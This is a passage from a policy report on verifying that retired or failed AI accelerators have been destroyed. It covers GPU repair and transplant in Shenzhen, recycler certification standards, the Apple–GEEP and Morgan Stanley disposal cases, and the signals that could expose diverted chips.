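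It is less clear whether the shops can repair memory faults. Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery* describes how the same shop got a gaming card working again after tracing one of its faults to the solder under a single memory chip. That card's memory chips are separate parts on the board, whereas an H100's memory shares a package with the die, so the repair is weak evidence that a shop could fix an H100's memory. Reuters lists memory diagnosis and repair among the services offered in Shenzhen but does not explain how extensive they are. It is therefore uncertain whether any shop could have restored the two Delta H100s whose row remapping had failed.

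Damage inside the package usually puts a GPU beyond repair. The die can crack, or the interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between the die and its memory, can delaminate, meaning that bonded layers separate. Tom's Hardware describes both as relatively rare. The failure of a cheap component can also destroy the die. In 3DTested's *GPU surgeon attempts to rescue fatally bent RTX 4090*, a gaming card arrived with what its owner thought was a melted connector, but a shorted transistor in the power circuit had destroyed the GPU, and the technician gave up on the repair.

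A GPU can therefore genuinely fail the vendor's test and be back in use six months later. The owner's report that it was dead would then be out of date, and the owner may not know. Whether a broken GPU counts as repairable also depends on money. Outside China, NVIDIA usually replaces a GPU that fails under warranty, so the customer has no reason to pay for a repair. In Shenzhen, the owner pays about $2,000 to have the same fault fixed. A broken A100 that was not worth fixing in 2025 may have become worth fixing once prices tripled.

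A verifier's records would have to allow for dead GPUs returning to use. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) analyzes GPU failures on Titan, a retired US supercomputer, using serial numbers, locations and lifespans that an earlier team had extracted from inventories and failure logs. A GPU position on Titan could fail several times, but the study keeps only the first failure because its purpose is to test a statistical method. A verifier would need the later failures just as much, along with the repeated inventories, because a serial number that disappears from one inventory and reappears in the next belongs to a GPU that came back.

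### Boards that have lost their GPUs

Shops can sometimes salvage parts from boards they cannot repair. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware review outlet, found independent shops salvaging chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs. Some of the resulting cards had more memory than NVIDIA's official versions. The reporters also spoke to a buyer in the United States who stripped graphics cards and shipped the GPUs to Chinese companies, in breach of US export law. The boards, with their serial numbers, presumably stayed in the United States.

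Most of the documented transplants involve gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* draws on a video of a production line at a Shenzhen company called CT. Workers there test new RTX 5090 cards, discard the defective ones and move the GPUs and memory chips from the rest to boards designed for AI servers. They then test each rebuilt card for 24 hours. The trade dates back to at least 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* cites *Financial Times* reporting that one factory repurposed about 1,000 cards in November of that year and about 4,000 in December.

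CT's source cards worked, so its leftover bare boards are useless only because someone removed the GPU. An owner could also remove the GPU from a working accelerator and present the board as dead.

None of these accounts describes a shop moving an H100's die to a new board. A shop would probably have to move the whole package, including the memory, to a board made for it, most likely from another H100. A shop that handles hundreds of H100s a month might well see one with a ruined board and another with a ruined die. A Tom's Hardware writer thinks the Shenzhen shops can probably resolder GPU packages, but no one has reported watching them do it.

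The stripped boards can pass for complete cards. In Tom's Hardware's *Seller gets scammed as eBay customer returns $4,000 RTX 5090*, a seller said he had tested a card before the sale and, when the customer returned it, noticed nothing wrong until he took off the cooler and found the GPU and memory gone. TweakTown (2026) describes an RTX 4080, bought locally for $200, whose heat sink and backplate looked intact although only the power components remained on the board. A repairer quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* says his shop receives stripped RTX 4090s all the time. These accounts come from traders and technicians, many were posted online, and they concern gaming cards, but there are enough of them to show that an outside inspection can fail to reveal that the GPU is gone.

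Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 returned to eBay seller with GPU and VRAM chips missing* describes a case that closely resembles a vendor return, in which the buyer sent the card back as faulty, giving the reason as "no video". An owner could try this with an accelerator by shipping a board with a genuine label, a valid RMA number and no GPU under the heat sink. NVIDIA's engineers would discover that the GPU was missing when they examined the board, but a clerk who scanned the label on arrival would not, so the receiving record would show the right serial number even though the chip was somewhere else.

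Removing a card's cooler reveals missing chips but may not reveal counterfeit ones. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* reports a card whose GPU and memory chips carried forged laser-etched markings. A buyer who doubts such a card can try to run it, but failure to run wouldn't expose a fake accelerator that its owner has declared dead, because a dead accelerator is expected to fail.

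### What happens to a count of board serial numbers

Suppose a verifier's list contains two H100s, on boards A and B. Board A has a burnt-out power circuit but an undamaged die, while board B is undamaged except for a cracked die. A shop moves the package from board A to board B, making one working GPU from two dead ones.

| What the owner does | What the list shows | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Reports A dead and B repaired | One working GPU | One working GPU, with A's die under B's number |
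| Reports both dead and sells the rebuilt GPU | No working GPUs | One working GPU under B's number |
| Reports both dead before the shop puts A's package on an unlisted board instead | No working GPUs | One working GPU under a number the verifier has never seen |

If the owner reports the repair, the total is right and the list is wrong only about which die survived. The error matters if board A goes to a shredder, because the contractor could truthfully certify the destruction of serial number A while A's die kept running under another serial number.

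If the owner reports both chips dead, the total is also wrong. At Delta's rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would replace about 450 each year. If shops could build one working GPU from every three of those, 150 would return to use annually while still listed as dead. The one-in-three ratio is only an illustration, because nobody has published the real proportion.

A verifier could detect some rebuilt GPUs by recording two identifiers for each GPU while it still works, such as the serial number and the UUID. If a recorded UUID later appears with an unrecorded serial number, or the other way round, someone has probably rebuilt the GPU. This works only if the UUID stays with the die, which NVIDIA does not guarantee in its manual, and the rebuilt GPU runs somewhere the verifier can query it.

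### Authorized refurbishment and independent repair

Like a GPU repaired in Shenzhen, one that NVIDIA refurbishes has failed and now works again. But NVIDIA has records of which return the board came from and which customer receives it next, so it could tell a verifier that the GPU is back in service. No rule requires it to do so.

Independent shops may keep records too, since they have to know who owns each GPU and what was wrong with it, but those records stay in the shop. The owner and repairer of a smuggled H100 gain nothing by sharing them, and no authority in China requires them to report the repair to a verifier abroad. Northwest Repair published a video of its work on the H200, but doing so does not update anyone's list of chips.

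NVIDIA disputes that the unofficial trade is significant. A spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". NVIDIA has an interest in customers believing this, and the shops also benefit from appearing busy. But customers were paying up to 20,000 yuan per repair, which is hard to explain if the repaired GPUs were useless.

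Unrecorded repair is unlikely to stay confined to China. Sources in BNN Bloomberg's article say NVIDIA's warranty normally lasts three years, so many H100s bought in 2023 went out of warranty during 2026. Their owners, and second-hand buyers with no support contract, have the same reason as owners in China to try a local shop.

An owner can also put a failed GPU back into circulation without repairing it, by selling it for parts or handing it to a recycler that resells boards. Even if the sale is lawful and the owner reported the failure honestly, the die then belongs to someone who never agreed to keep a usage log.

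## How recyclers document and certify destruction

Owners of large fleets often hire IT asset disposition (ITAD) companies to dispose of old servers. These contractors collect the equipment, wipe it, resell what they can and recycle or shred the rest. When they destroy equipment, they can issue a certificate of destruction, a signed statement that lists the destroyed items and gives the method and date. The certificate is useful to a verifier because someone other than the owner signs it. But its value as evidence about a particular GPU depends on what the contractor recorded before destroying it, and industry standards leave much of that to the contract.

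A recycler that handles retired AI accelerators might hold any of three certifications. NAID AAA, run by the trade association i-SIGMA, mainly covers the secure destruction of data. R2v3, published by the non-profit SERI, and e-Stewards, published by the environmental group Basel Action Network, mainly cover responsible reuse and recycling. A recycler can hold more than one, and e-Stewards certification requires NAID AAA.

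### From the owner's list to the receiving scan

The owner begins with an asset list. If the list is organized by server, it has four lines for this pallet, each with a chassis serial number, and omits the 32 GPUs. A verifier would need a list of the GPUs' serial numbers, and someone other than the owner would have to compare it with the labels before the servers left the building.

i-SIGMA's *Certification Specifications Reference Manual* (2026) requires the contractor, at pickup, to give the client a receipt stating the type and quantity of the material. A receipt for "four servers" would meet this requirement, and it would be accurate even if the owner had already removed all the GPUs.

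The truck must have a lockable cab and an enclosed, lockable box, and the contractor needs a way to track its route, such as GPS. An owner who wants more security can put numbered seals on the pallet to show whether anyone opens it on the way. Seals applied by the owner's staff are not evidence of what was inside when the truck left.

i-SIGMA also allows the pallet to stop along the way, for up to three business days at a collection site and up to 15 at a transfer station, where workers may sort and repackage the goods. If a subcontractor takes custody, the contractor must give the client its name and describe its role in writing. Nobody has to record the GPUs' serial numbers at any of these handovers.

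The scan at the recycler's dock is therefore important, because if a worker opens each server and scans each GPU's label, an outside company has recorded the chips' identity while they are still whole. The recycling standards require less exact records. According to SERI's *Summary of R2v3 Requirements* (2021), a recycler must keep detailed records of the streams of equipment that come in, how processing changes them and what goes out, but a stream is a much coarser unit than a GPU.

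Basel Action Network's *The e-Stewards Standard for Ethical and Responsible Reuse, Recycling, and Disposition* (2022) also requires recyclers to track all equipment and, at least every six months, to compare what came in with what went out and what remains in stock, by weight, number of units or both. They have to take corrective action only if the difference exceeds 5%. A recycler that took in 1,000 tonnes over six months could therefore be missing 50 tonnes without having to act. That is the weight of 25,000 GPU modules, if each weighs 2 kg with its heat sink. The tolerance is sensible for a business that handles mixed scrap, but the loss of 32 GPUs would fall well within it.

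### Why recyclers have reason to sell working GPUs

Next, the recycler sorts the equipment for resale, parts or scrap. The standards are designed to keep data out of the wrong hands and ensure that waste is handled properly, so a secure disposal service does not necessarily shred everything.

A common reference for erasing data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. It defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88* summarizes the guide's three methods. "Clear" overwrites the storage that users can reach, "purge" uses stronger techniques that should prevent data recovery in a laboratory, and "destroy" makes the storage device physically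 unusable. A company that has successfully purged a drive can therefore sell it intact instead of shredding it.

Recyclers have even less reason to shred a GPU. An H100's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Its InfoROM keeps its contents, but it holds details of the board rather than customers' files. SERI's *Guidance for Developing an R2v3 Data Sanitization Plan* defines data as private, confidential, licensed or proprietary information on a device or memory component, and asks recyclers to work out which of the items they handle can store it. A recycler could reasonably decide that only the servers' drives can, and not the GPUs. Some owners will be more cautious, including those who pay NVIDIA to let them keep failed parts, but they would have to specify destruction themselves.

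The environmental rules favor resale more directly. SERI's *R2 Guidance & Knowledge Base* explains that R2v3 requires reuse before recycling where possible. NAID AAA also allows a contractor to sell refurbished equipment if a certified company has erased the equipment's memory devices and the client knows about the sale. A recycler could follow all these rules and still put the pallet's 32 GPUs up for sale. If the contract doesn't require destruction, an owner who assumes the GPUs were shredded may in good faith report destruction that never happened.

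Resale also leaves a better record of a GPU's identity than shredding does. For each item sold for reuse, an e-Stewards recycler must keep a record of the type, the maker, the test results and the unique identification number, if the manufacturer assigned one. The file on a resold H100 would therefore include its serial number and evidence that it worked. A verifier who obtained that file could disprove a claim that the GPU had been destroyed.

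But the file may not identify the chip's new owner. Under the e-Stewards rules, a recycler does not have to disclose the buyer if it has evidence that everything in the shipment passed its tests and sold for at least three times the scrap price. A working H100 would easily meet that condition. The standard also exempts common, low-value components from individual numbering if they hold no data, and it lists integrated circuits and printed circuit boards among them. An H100 is not low-value, but a recycler who read the exemption loosely could strip GPUs from their boards and sell them by weight, with no serial numbers.

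### Which serial numbers the paperwork contains

The paperwork for the pallet may still list many serial numbers, because the servers contain drives. Under NAID AAA, the contractor records the serial number of every hard drive it destroys and returns the list to the client, unless the client has signed an opt-out agreement. For solid-state drives, it does so "where possible". If the contractor wipes the drives instead, the client gets a receipt or certificate with the drives' unique identifiers. R2v3 has a similar rule for wiping. SERI's *R2v3 Formal Interpretation 1.0 Data Sanitization Software* (2022) requires the software to record the result for each identifier.

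An owner could therefore give a verifier a genuine certificate from a certified contractor that covers the right four servers, but whose long list of serial numbers includes only drives. The owner might not notice that the accelerators aren't listed.

NAID AAA has a separate endorsement for "product destruction" that fits a GPU better. It covers items that carry no information, such as counterfeits, surplus stock and returned goods, whether defective or usable. Before the work begins, the contractor must give the client a detailed account of how it will destroy the product. It must keep the agreement for three years, and its workers must agree in writing not to take or use the goods. The endorsement does not require a list of serial numbers, so an owner who wants one has to ask for it.

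The record of how a product was destroyed also matters, because the standard varies by product. i-SIGMA requires contractors to damage a hard drive until its platters will not engage and a solid-state drive until it is unusable. For other products, the standard is whatever the parties agreed. Repair shops already salvage chips from dead boards, so drilling a hole through an H100's board might leave the chip usable. An agreement meant to satisfy a verifier would have to require the contractor to break the die.

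One way to define destruction is by fragment size. For Australian government work, i-SIGMA requires electronic media to pass through a 9 mm mesh, or 3 mm if the data is classified secret or top secret. An H100's die is nearly 3 cm across, so an intact one could not pass through either mesh.

| Certification | When the contractor records serial numbers | Who checks the contractor | Duties once the goods leave |
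|---|---|---|---|
| R2v3 | For each device wiped with software | An outside certification body | Tracking to final disposition, or to the next R2v3 facility |
| e-Stewards | For each numbered item sold for reuse, except minor components | An outside certification body, plus yearly internal audits | Tracking of hazardous and problematic materials to final disposition |
| NAID AAA, drives | For each drive unless the client opts out; for solid-state drives, where possible | i-SIGMA, every two years and without notice | Remnants go to a company with environmental certification |
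| NAID AAA, product destruction | No requirement | i-SIGMA, every two years and without notice | The same rule for remnants of circuit boards |

### Cameras, witnesses and auditors

A NAID AAA facility has to film the destruction. Cameras cover the entrances and all processing, clearly enough to identify people and what they are doing. The footage could show a worker feeding GPU modules into a shredder, but probably not the number on each label.

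Recyclers need to keep the recordings for only 90 days. If owners reported to a verifier once a quarter, footage of a GPU shredded on the first day of the quarter could be gone by the time the verifier read the report. To use the footage, the verifier would need the contract to set a longer period, or would have to copy the footage soon after the shredding.

Ordinary NAID AAA rules do not require an outside witness, but the Australian government endorsement lets agencies escort their material, watch its destruction, and then inspect the conveyor belts, feed chutes and cutting chambers for anything left whole. It also requires the contractor to account for the material when loading it, unloading it and feeding it into the machine. A witness does not have to rely on the owner's paperwork, which is why arms-control treaties have also used observed destruction.

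Other clients can arrange something similar. Under i-SIGMA's manual, a facility may admit clients as supervised visitors, and it must keep its visitor log for a year. NAID AAA also covers shredding trucks that go to the client's premises. A verifier's representative could read the label in the data center, walk with the module to the truck and watch it go in. This would avoid the warehouse stops and any doubt about what was on the pallet.

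Audits are a weaker safeguard for any particular GPU. i-SIGMA sends its own auditors on a scheduled visit every two years and may also send them unannounced. They watch the destruction process, check that 90 days of footage exist and view four two-minute samples of it. This gives some assurance that the contractor's system works, but an auditor is unlikely to have seen the pallet that held a particular GPU.

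The fine for a first breach of one of the most serious rules is $1,000, far less than a working H100 would sell for. A contractor can also lose its certification for repeated breaches, which probably matters more to a company that depends on it for business. A certificate of destruction can still be wrong, and Apple and Morgan Stanley both handed over equipment that was not destroyed as planned.

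### What remains after shredding

A barcode might survive shredding by chance on a large piece, but nobody can rely on this. Without a barcode, the fragments provide evidence only about the material.

Weighing the scrap can show that the quantity is plausible. If the modules weighed 2 kg each, 32 modules should leave about 64 kg of scrap, less any heat sinks the recycler removed first. But 64 kg of old network cards would weigh the same. An assay, a laboratory analysis of what a sample contains, could show whether the fragments have the metals and silicon expected of GPU boards. It could not easily distinguish H100s from cheaper graphics cards made of similar materials, and it could not distinguish one H100 from another. Either test is worth doing only if the recycler keeps the batch separate from other clients' scrap until someone has examined it.

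A certificate that records only weight, such as "500 kg of server equipment", does not identify which chips were destroyed. If three more GPUs stopped sending logs that month, the owner could claim they were in the same load, and nothing on the certificate would disprove it.

A list of serial numbers made just before shredding is much harder to apply to other GPUs, because it identifies 32 specific ones. If one of those numbers also appears on another certificate, or on a working GPU a year later, at least one record is wrong or somebody has moved a label. The verifier can compare the list with the owner's earlier inventory and the vendor's records of returns.

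The list may be unreliable because a worker could have copied the serial numbers from the owner's asset list without looking at the GPUs, and the certificate would look the same. Scanner records with a time for each label would be better evidence, especially if the contractor sent them straight to the verifier. The certificate should also name the person who scanned the labels, the place, the machine and its screen size, so a verifier can compare it with the footage.

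Even a careful scan can record a stripped board, like the graphics cards that reached repairers without their GPUs, so someone has to take off the heat sinks to check for the chips. If the owner had stripped eight of the 32 modules and an inspector opened four at random, the inspector would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one empty module. That chance would fall to one in eight if the owner had stripped only one. Opening all 32 would take longer but would find every empty module, although a convincing fake might still pass.

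### Scrap that changes hands or crosses a border

The recycler normally sells the fragments to another company, which recovers the metals. Under NAID AAA, whoever receives the remains of drives or circuit boards must be certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. The recycler also keeps a list of these recipients.

R2v3 lets a recycler stop tracking controlled material at the first R2-certified company downstream, according to SERI's *Highlights Sheet 2021* (2021). To use this option, the recycler must register its part of the chain with SERI and report any changes before shipping. Otherwise, it must track the material to its final disposition. Resource Recycling, a trade publication, reported that the drafters had struggled to balance transparency with recyclers' wish to keep their business partners confidential. SERI keeps the resulting register of companies secure. A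 verifier with access to the register could learn where a recycler's scrap goes, but not which GPUs the scrap contained.

The e-Stewards standard requires recyclers to track hazardous and other problematic materials through every company that processes them. The recycler keeps records of its own shipments and proof that the next company received them. For most companies further down the chain, it collects a yearly sample of shipping records from at least three randomly chosen months. Tracking ends when an item reaches "final disposition", which includes scrap becoming a usable raw material and a GPU passing its tests and meeting the requirements for reuse. Recyclers therefore don't have to keep tracking reusable GPUs, although a verifier would most want to follow these.

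If the scrap goes abroad, there may also be government records under the Basel Convention, a treaty on international shipments of waste. Since January 2025, its consent procedure has covered non-hazardous as well as hazardous electronic waste. The exporting side notifies the countries involved, and the importing country must agree before the shipment leaves. Each party that takes charge of the waste signs a movement document that travels with it. The final facility reports when it receives the load and again when it has completed the disposal.

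These signatures come close to a chain of custody, and the owner does not control some of the records. But the records identify a load by its type of waste and quantity, and the rules do not require the serial numbers of the chips inside. The United States has not ratified the convention, so American exports may involve different paperwork.

A tested, working GPU exported for reuse is generally not waste, so it needs no movement document. An e-Stewards recycler must still attach a declaration with the quantity, make, test status and, if available, model number. The recycler must also give officials and customers access to the full identifying records, for example through an itemized packing list. For an H100, those records should include the serial number.

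## Apple and Morgan Stanley equipment that was not destroyed as planned

Apple and Morgan Stanley both paid contractors to dispose of old equipment and received certificates for the work, then later learned that other people had some of the equipment. Neither case involved AI accelerators, but together they show how a false or empty certificate gets issued and what it takes to expose one.

### Apple's devices at GEEP Canada

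In November 2014, Apple hired GEEP Canada, an electronics recycler in Barrie, Ontario, to destroy used iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches. The contract gave GEEP 45 days to destroy each device and required it to certify their destruction, according to court records described in *The details on Apple's lawsuit against GEEP Canada* (Paben, 2020). Apple still owned everything it sent and could inspect the plant, according to *Apple iPhone Recycling Program Has Secrets* (Carr, 2024). Staff took the devices apart in a locked room with cameras and a metal detector, and Apple's representatives sometimes escorted the forklifts from there to the shredders.

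Apple recorded the serial number of every device it shipped to GEEP. *Apple sues Ontario electronics recycling firm* (Schwartz, 2020) lists 531,966 iPhones, 25,673 iPads and 19,277 Watches for January 2015 to December 2017, a total of 576,916 devices. Apple sued in January 2020, alleging that GEEP had failed to destroy nearly 100,000 of them and that about 18% of the total had since been active on mobile networks. Carr's more exact count of at least 99,975 devices is 17.3% of the total, which roughly agrees with the 18% figure.

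Apple alleges that employees moved devices to parts of the plant the cameras did not cover, altered records to account for the missing weight, and shipped the devices out labelled as copper bearings. GEEP then issued certificates of destruction for them. GEEP later concluded that the loads had gone to Whitby Recycling, a scrap broker about 90 minutes away.

The false label would defeat the weight comparisons that recycling standards rely on, because the phones left the plant in a recorded shipment of scrap. The recorded weights could still match while the phones went to a reseller. Carr reports a similar trick from redacted legal filings about Tes-Amm, a recycler in Singapore. Workers there allegedly stole Apple parts and mixed other scrap with Apple's so that the weights still matched. Tes-Amm would not comment on its clients. Apple also examines the mix of metals from each batch, which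 might catch a substitution if the replacement scrap has a different composition.

### How the serial numbers exposed the gap

Apple found the missing devices by comparing two lists. The first contained the serial numbers it had recorded before shipping. Once the 45 days had passed, every device on that list should have been destroyed.

The second list was of devices in use. A phone transmits an identifier when it joins a mobile network, and an iPhone also contacts Apple's servers when a new user sets it up. When someone in China activated one of the diverted phones, this left a record that neither GEEP nor the buyer controlled. Apple then looked for devices on both lists. Each match was a device that GEEP should have destroyed but someone was using, and Apple could establish this without examining the phone or trusting GEEP's paperwork.

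In a surprise inspection of the plant in August 2017, Apple's auditors also found discrepancies in the records and two bins of intact Watches away from the cameras. Carr could not establish when Apple first noticed a problem, so it is unclear whether the activations prompted the inspection or only confirmed its results. Detection was slow in either case, as Apple is suing for the proceeds of sales going back to November 2015, 21 months before the inspection.

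The network check also missed some devices. Apple pointed out that devices with only Wi-Fi would not appear on a carrier's network, and neither would phones that nobody had connected. Phones that a buyer had broken up for parts would not appear either. So 18% is a minimum for this recycler, and the absence of the other 82% from the network does not prove that GEEP shredded them.

Weight records would probably have revealed less than the serial numbers did. According to Apple's suit, at least 11,766 pounds (about 5,340 kg) of devices left the plant undestroyed. Dividing that weight by 99,975 devices gives 53 g each, less than half the weight of an iPhone from those years. Both figures are minimums, and someone may have removed parts first, but the serial numbers evidently accounted for many devices that the weight did not.

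GEEP agreed that Apple's devices had gone missing but denied liability. It blamed three former employees, who it said had falsified the destruction records and hidden the scheme from management. In July 2020, it brought its own claim against the former employees, Whitby Recycling and Whitby's president. Apple said that senior managers were part of the scheme and that GEEP's directors knew or should have known about it. One of the former employees denied involvement, and a lawyer for Whitby and its president told Carr that the president had only bought and sold scrap metal.

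No court decided who was right. MacTech (2025) reports that the Ontario court dismissed Apple's suit "without costs" in late January 2025, at Apple's request. According to iDrop News' *Apple Drops Lawsuit Against Recycler That Resold iPhones Instead of Destroying Them*, Apple filed its motion one day before the case would have been automatically terminated at the five-year limit. Both sides accepted that the diversion happened, so that fact is fairly well established. If GEEP's account is true, a verifier has a further reason for caution, because a recycler's managers could sign false certificates without knowing they were false.

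### Morgan Stanley's data-center equipment

The second case is closer to GPU disposal because much of the equipment came from data centers. In September 2022, Morgan Stanley Smith Barney, the bank's brokerage business, agreed to pay a $35 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings in the SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022).

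Morgan Stanley had hired a moving company to clear two data centers, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. The mover had no experience in destroying data. It had bid for the job with an e-waste company, which the SEC calls IT Corp A. Under the contract, IT Corp A would wipe and resell the equipment, and Morgan Stanley would get 60% to 70% of the proceeds. The firm would also receive inventories showing what had happened to the devices, and certificates for those destroyed.

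For a short time in 2016, the arrangement worked roughly as planned. IT Corp A entered the devices in a database that Morgan Stanley could consult directly, although nobody there did. Then, without telling Morgan Stanley, the mover stopped using IT Corp A and began selling the equipment to another company, IT Corp B. IT Corp A stopped adding entries to the database and issuing certificates. If Morgan Stanley had been checking the database, it could have asked why the entries had stopped, as a verifier would when a usage log stops.

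IT Corp B gave the mover certificates of indemnification, in which it stated only that it had taken possession of the equipment and accepted the risk of loss. The mover emailed these to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction and billed for wiping that nobody had done. Morgan Stanley did not review the certificates, whose IT Corp B letterhead would have shown that an unapproved company had the equipment.

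Morgan Stanley's court papers identify the mover as Triple Crown and the buyer as AnythingIT, which sold the equipment to KruseCom, according to Resource Recycling. Morgan Stanley wrote that AnythingIT had failed to wipe the devices, and AnythingIT replied that nobody had hired it to do so. The SEC's findings support AnythingIT, since the mover never asked IT Corp B to destroy data and IT Corp B understood that someone had already wiped the drives.

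The mover sold about 4,900 pieces of equipment. Morgan Stanley learned of the problem in October 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say he had bought hard drives on an auction site and could read the firm's data on them. Morgan Stanley bought those drives back and obtained another 14 from a different buyer in 2021, but the vast majority of the drives were still missing, according to the SEC's order.

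### The records Morgan Stanley lacked

Morgan Stanley often had few records of what had happened to other equipment. It had also hired the mover to clear a data center in New York City, but it had no certificates for that job and could not establish how many devices had left or what kind they were. Its only evidence that 8,000 backup tapes had been destroyed was an email IT Corp B sent about 18 months later. The email confirmed that IT Corp B had sent the tapes for incineration, but said it had used a different lot number from the one in question. According to the SEC, another unapproved company had done the work.

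Customers who sued over the lost data alleged that staff had tracked the retired devices with inventory software early in the project and then stopped (Staub, 2021, *Morgan Stanley ‘ignored industry standards’ in data breach*). They also alleged that Morgan Stanley had replaced IBM, its previous contractor, to save about $100,000. Morgan Stanley disputed the allegations.

A smaller job in Weehawken, New Jersey, is a more useful example for a verifier because the records did not match even though the equipment had been destroyed. In early 2017, the mover supplied a certificate for 61 servers. Morgan Stanley asked for a new one because its rules required a certificate listing each of the 244 hard drives inside them. The serial numbers on the second certificate did not match Morgan Stanley's records, which raised the possibility that someone had swapped the drives.

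The serial numbers didn't match because each drive had more than one, and the two companies had recorded different ones. The drives no longer existed, so nobody could check them again, but Morgan Stanley eventually resolved the mismatch with information from the server and drive manufacturers.

The same could easily happen with GPUs, which also have several identifiers. If an owner's inventory lists UUIDs and a recycler scans printed labels, none of the entries will match, even if the recycler shredded every chip. A verifier would need to specify the identifier in advance, or have the manufacturer's record of which identifiers belong to the same GPU.

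### Signals that could reveal a GPU still in use

A mobile network exposed the diverted phones, and leftover data exposed the drives. Neither signal works well for accelerators. A phone loses much of its value if it never joins a network, but an H100 can do all its work in a private cluster with no outside connection. A used H100 also would not normally contain the previous owner's files for a buyer to find and report.

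The chip's new holder might still contact the vendor for other reasons:

| Signal | What it could reveal | How it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty claim | The board's serial number and who is returning it | The holder uses an independent repair shop or a spare |
| Support request | The serial number, if the diagnostic files include it | The holder solves the problem without the vendor |
| Driver download | That someone wants the software, but not necessarily for which GPU | The holder copies the files from another computer |
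| Remote attestation | Proof of a particular working chip's identity | The holder never requests it |
| Resale listing | The serial number, if a photograph shows the label | The seller hides the label or sells privately |

Avoiding the last three costs almost nothing. Giving up warranty service costs more because a failed H100 is expensive to replace, but a second-hand buyer may have no warranty anyway, and independent shops also do repairs.

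These signals would work best for finding equipment whose holders have nothing to hide. The consultant in Oklahoma contacted Morgan Stanley because he had bought the drives openly and saw no reason to keep quiet. A small company that bought an H100 from a dishonest recycler might send NVIDIA the chip's serial number with a support request, unaware that a certificate listed the chip as shredded. Someone who had deliberately moved a thousand GPUs to a hidden data center would know not to send NVIDIA their serial numbers.

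The chance of detection also depends on the number of separate buyers. If each diverted GPU has a 1% chance of coming to the vendor's attention, and 100 of them go to 100 unconnected buyers, the chance that at least one comes to light is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For ten GPUs sold to ten such buyers, it is just under 10%. If all 100 go to one careful buyer, the chances are not independent, because that buyer can decide to keep every GPU offline. Apple's phones were spread among many users, who activated tens of thousands of them.

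Someone also has to compare the list of devices reported destroyed with records of devices that turn up later. Apple had made and owned its devices, and it wanted to know what had happened to them. In a monitoring scheme, by contrast, the owner who reports a GPU's destruction may be the one diverting it, and NVIDIA would not know about the report unless the verifier passed on the serial number. If NVIDIA had a list of GPUs reported destroyed, it could check its support cases and returns against that list. No rule requires this today. Proposed location checks on working chips would make it harder to keep a diverted GPU hidden, but those checks also need a network connection.

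### How often recyclers divert equipment

Neither case gives a general rate of false certificates. Apple's 18% figure comes from one recycler that Apple had reason to sue, and nobody knows how many other recyclers shredded everything they received. A better estimate would come from tracking a sample of equipment chosen before anyone knew where it would go.

The Basel Action Network (BAN), which founded the e-Stewards certification, came closest to this in 2014 and 2015. According to Recycling Today, it hid GPS trackers in 205 old printers and monitors and delivered them to charities and recyclers across the United States. Resource Recycling reports BAN's main result, that 40% of 152 deliveries to recycling companies ended in export. *Tracking E-Waste Across the World*, from BAN's project partner, the MIT Senseable City Lab, reports that 65 of the first 200 trackers, or 32.5%, went abroad.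 This share is probably lower because it includes devices left with charities.

Fortune (2016) lists one exporter with e-Stewards certification, nine with R2 and 17 with neither. The e-Stewards company, Total Reclaim in Seattle, lost its certification for two years, and Washington State fined it $444,000 for illegally exporting screens and monitors that contained hazardous materials.

A verifier should not use 40% as the chance that a certificate for a GPU is false, because BAN measured exports, and a recycler can export a device without having certified its destruction. The devices were also worth very little, so recyclers were tempted to avoid the cost of recycling them properly, whereas someone holding a working H100 would be tempted to sell it, possibly to a buyer in the same city. The rate of false certificates for GPUs could be higher because the chips are valuable, or lower because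 owners watch valuable equipment more closely.

Later checks on certified recyclers do not give a usable rate either. Resource Recycling reported in 2021 that SERI, which administers R2, paid for one tracker for each of 100 companies. The companies attached the trackers themselves, which helps an honest recycler follow its buyers but does not test the recycler. The e-Stewards program did test recyclers in 2021 and 2022, using unannounced inspections and randomly delivered trackers. It announced that 18 companies had complied, according to Recycling Today, but a rate would also require the number that failed. Resource Recycling reported that 51 companies or facilities had lost R2 certificates in 2025 by late October, but that count does not separate false destruction records from other breaches.

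In its 2025 investigation, BAN estimated volumes rather than rates. It attributed more than 10,000 containers of potential e-waste to ten exporters over about two years, according to Fortune (2025). One exporter, Semsotai, replied that it exports only working components for reuse and accused BAN of bias. Even if Semsotai exports only working components, its shipments matter to a verifier because a GPU exported for reuse can still compute.

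Morgan Stanley retired 500 network devices from its branch offices in 2019 and found in February 2020 that four devices were missing. If all four came from that batch, as the SEC's account suggests, the firm had lost track of 0.8% of it. Nobody showed that they were stolen. A verifier should therefore expect some GPUs to disappear from an honest owner's records.

A verifier could measure diversion directly by hiding trackers in a random sample of GPU modules sent for destruction. If a recycler diverted 18% of its modules at random, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one of ten tracked modules was among them. If it diverted only 1%, the verifier would need about 300 trackers for a 95% chance. A thief who removed the heat sinks might also find the trackers before they revealed the diversion.

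## The US export rule on replacing defective parts abroad

When an American company replaces a failed GPU in another country, US export law may require someone to destroy the old one or send it back. The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Few rules come as close to what a verifier would want, because this one allows a new chip to be exported only if an old one permanently leaves service. For AI chips, however, the regulations do not specifically require a record showing that the old chip was destroyed or returned.

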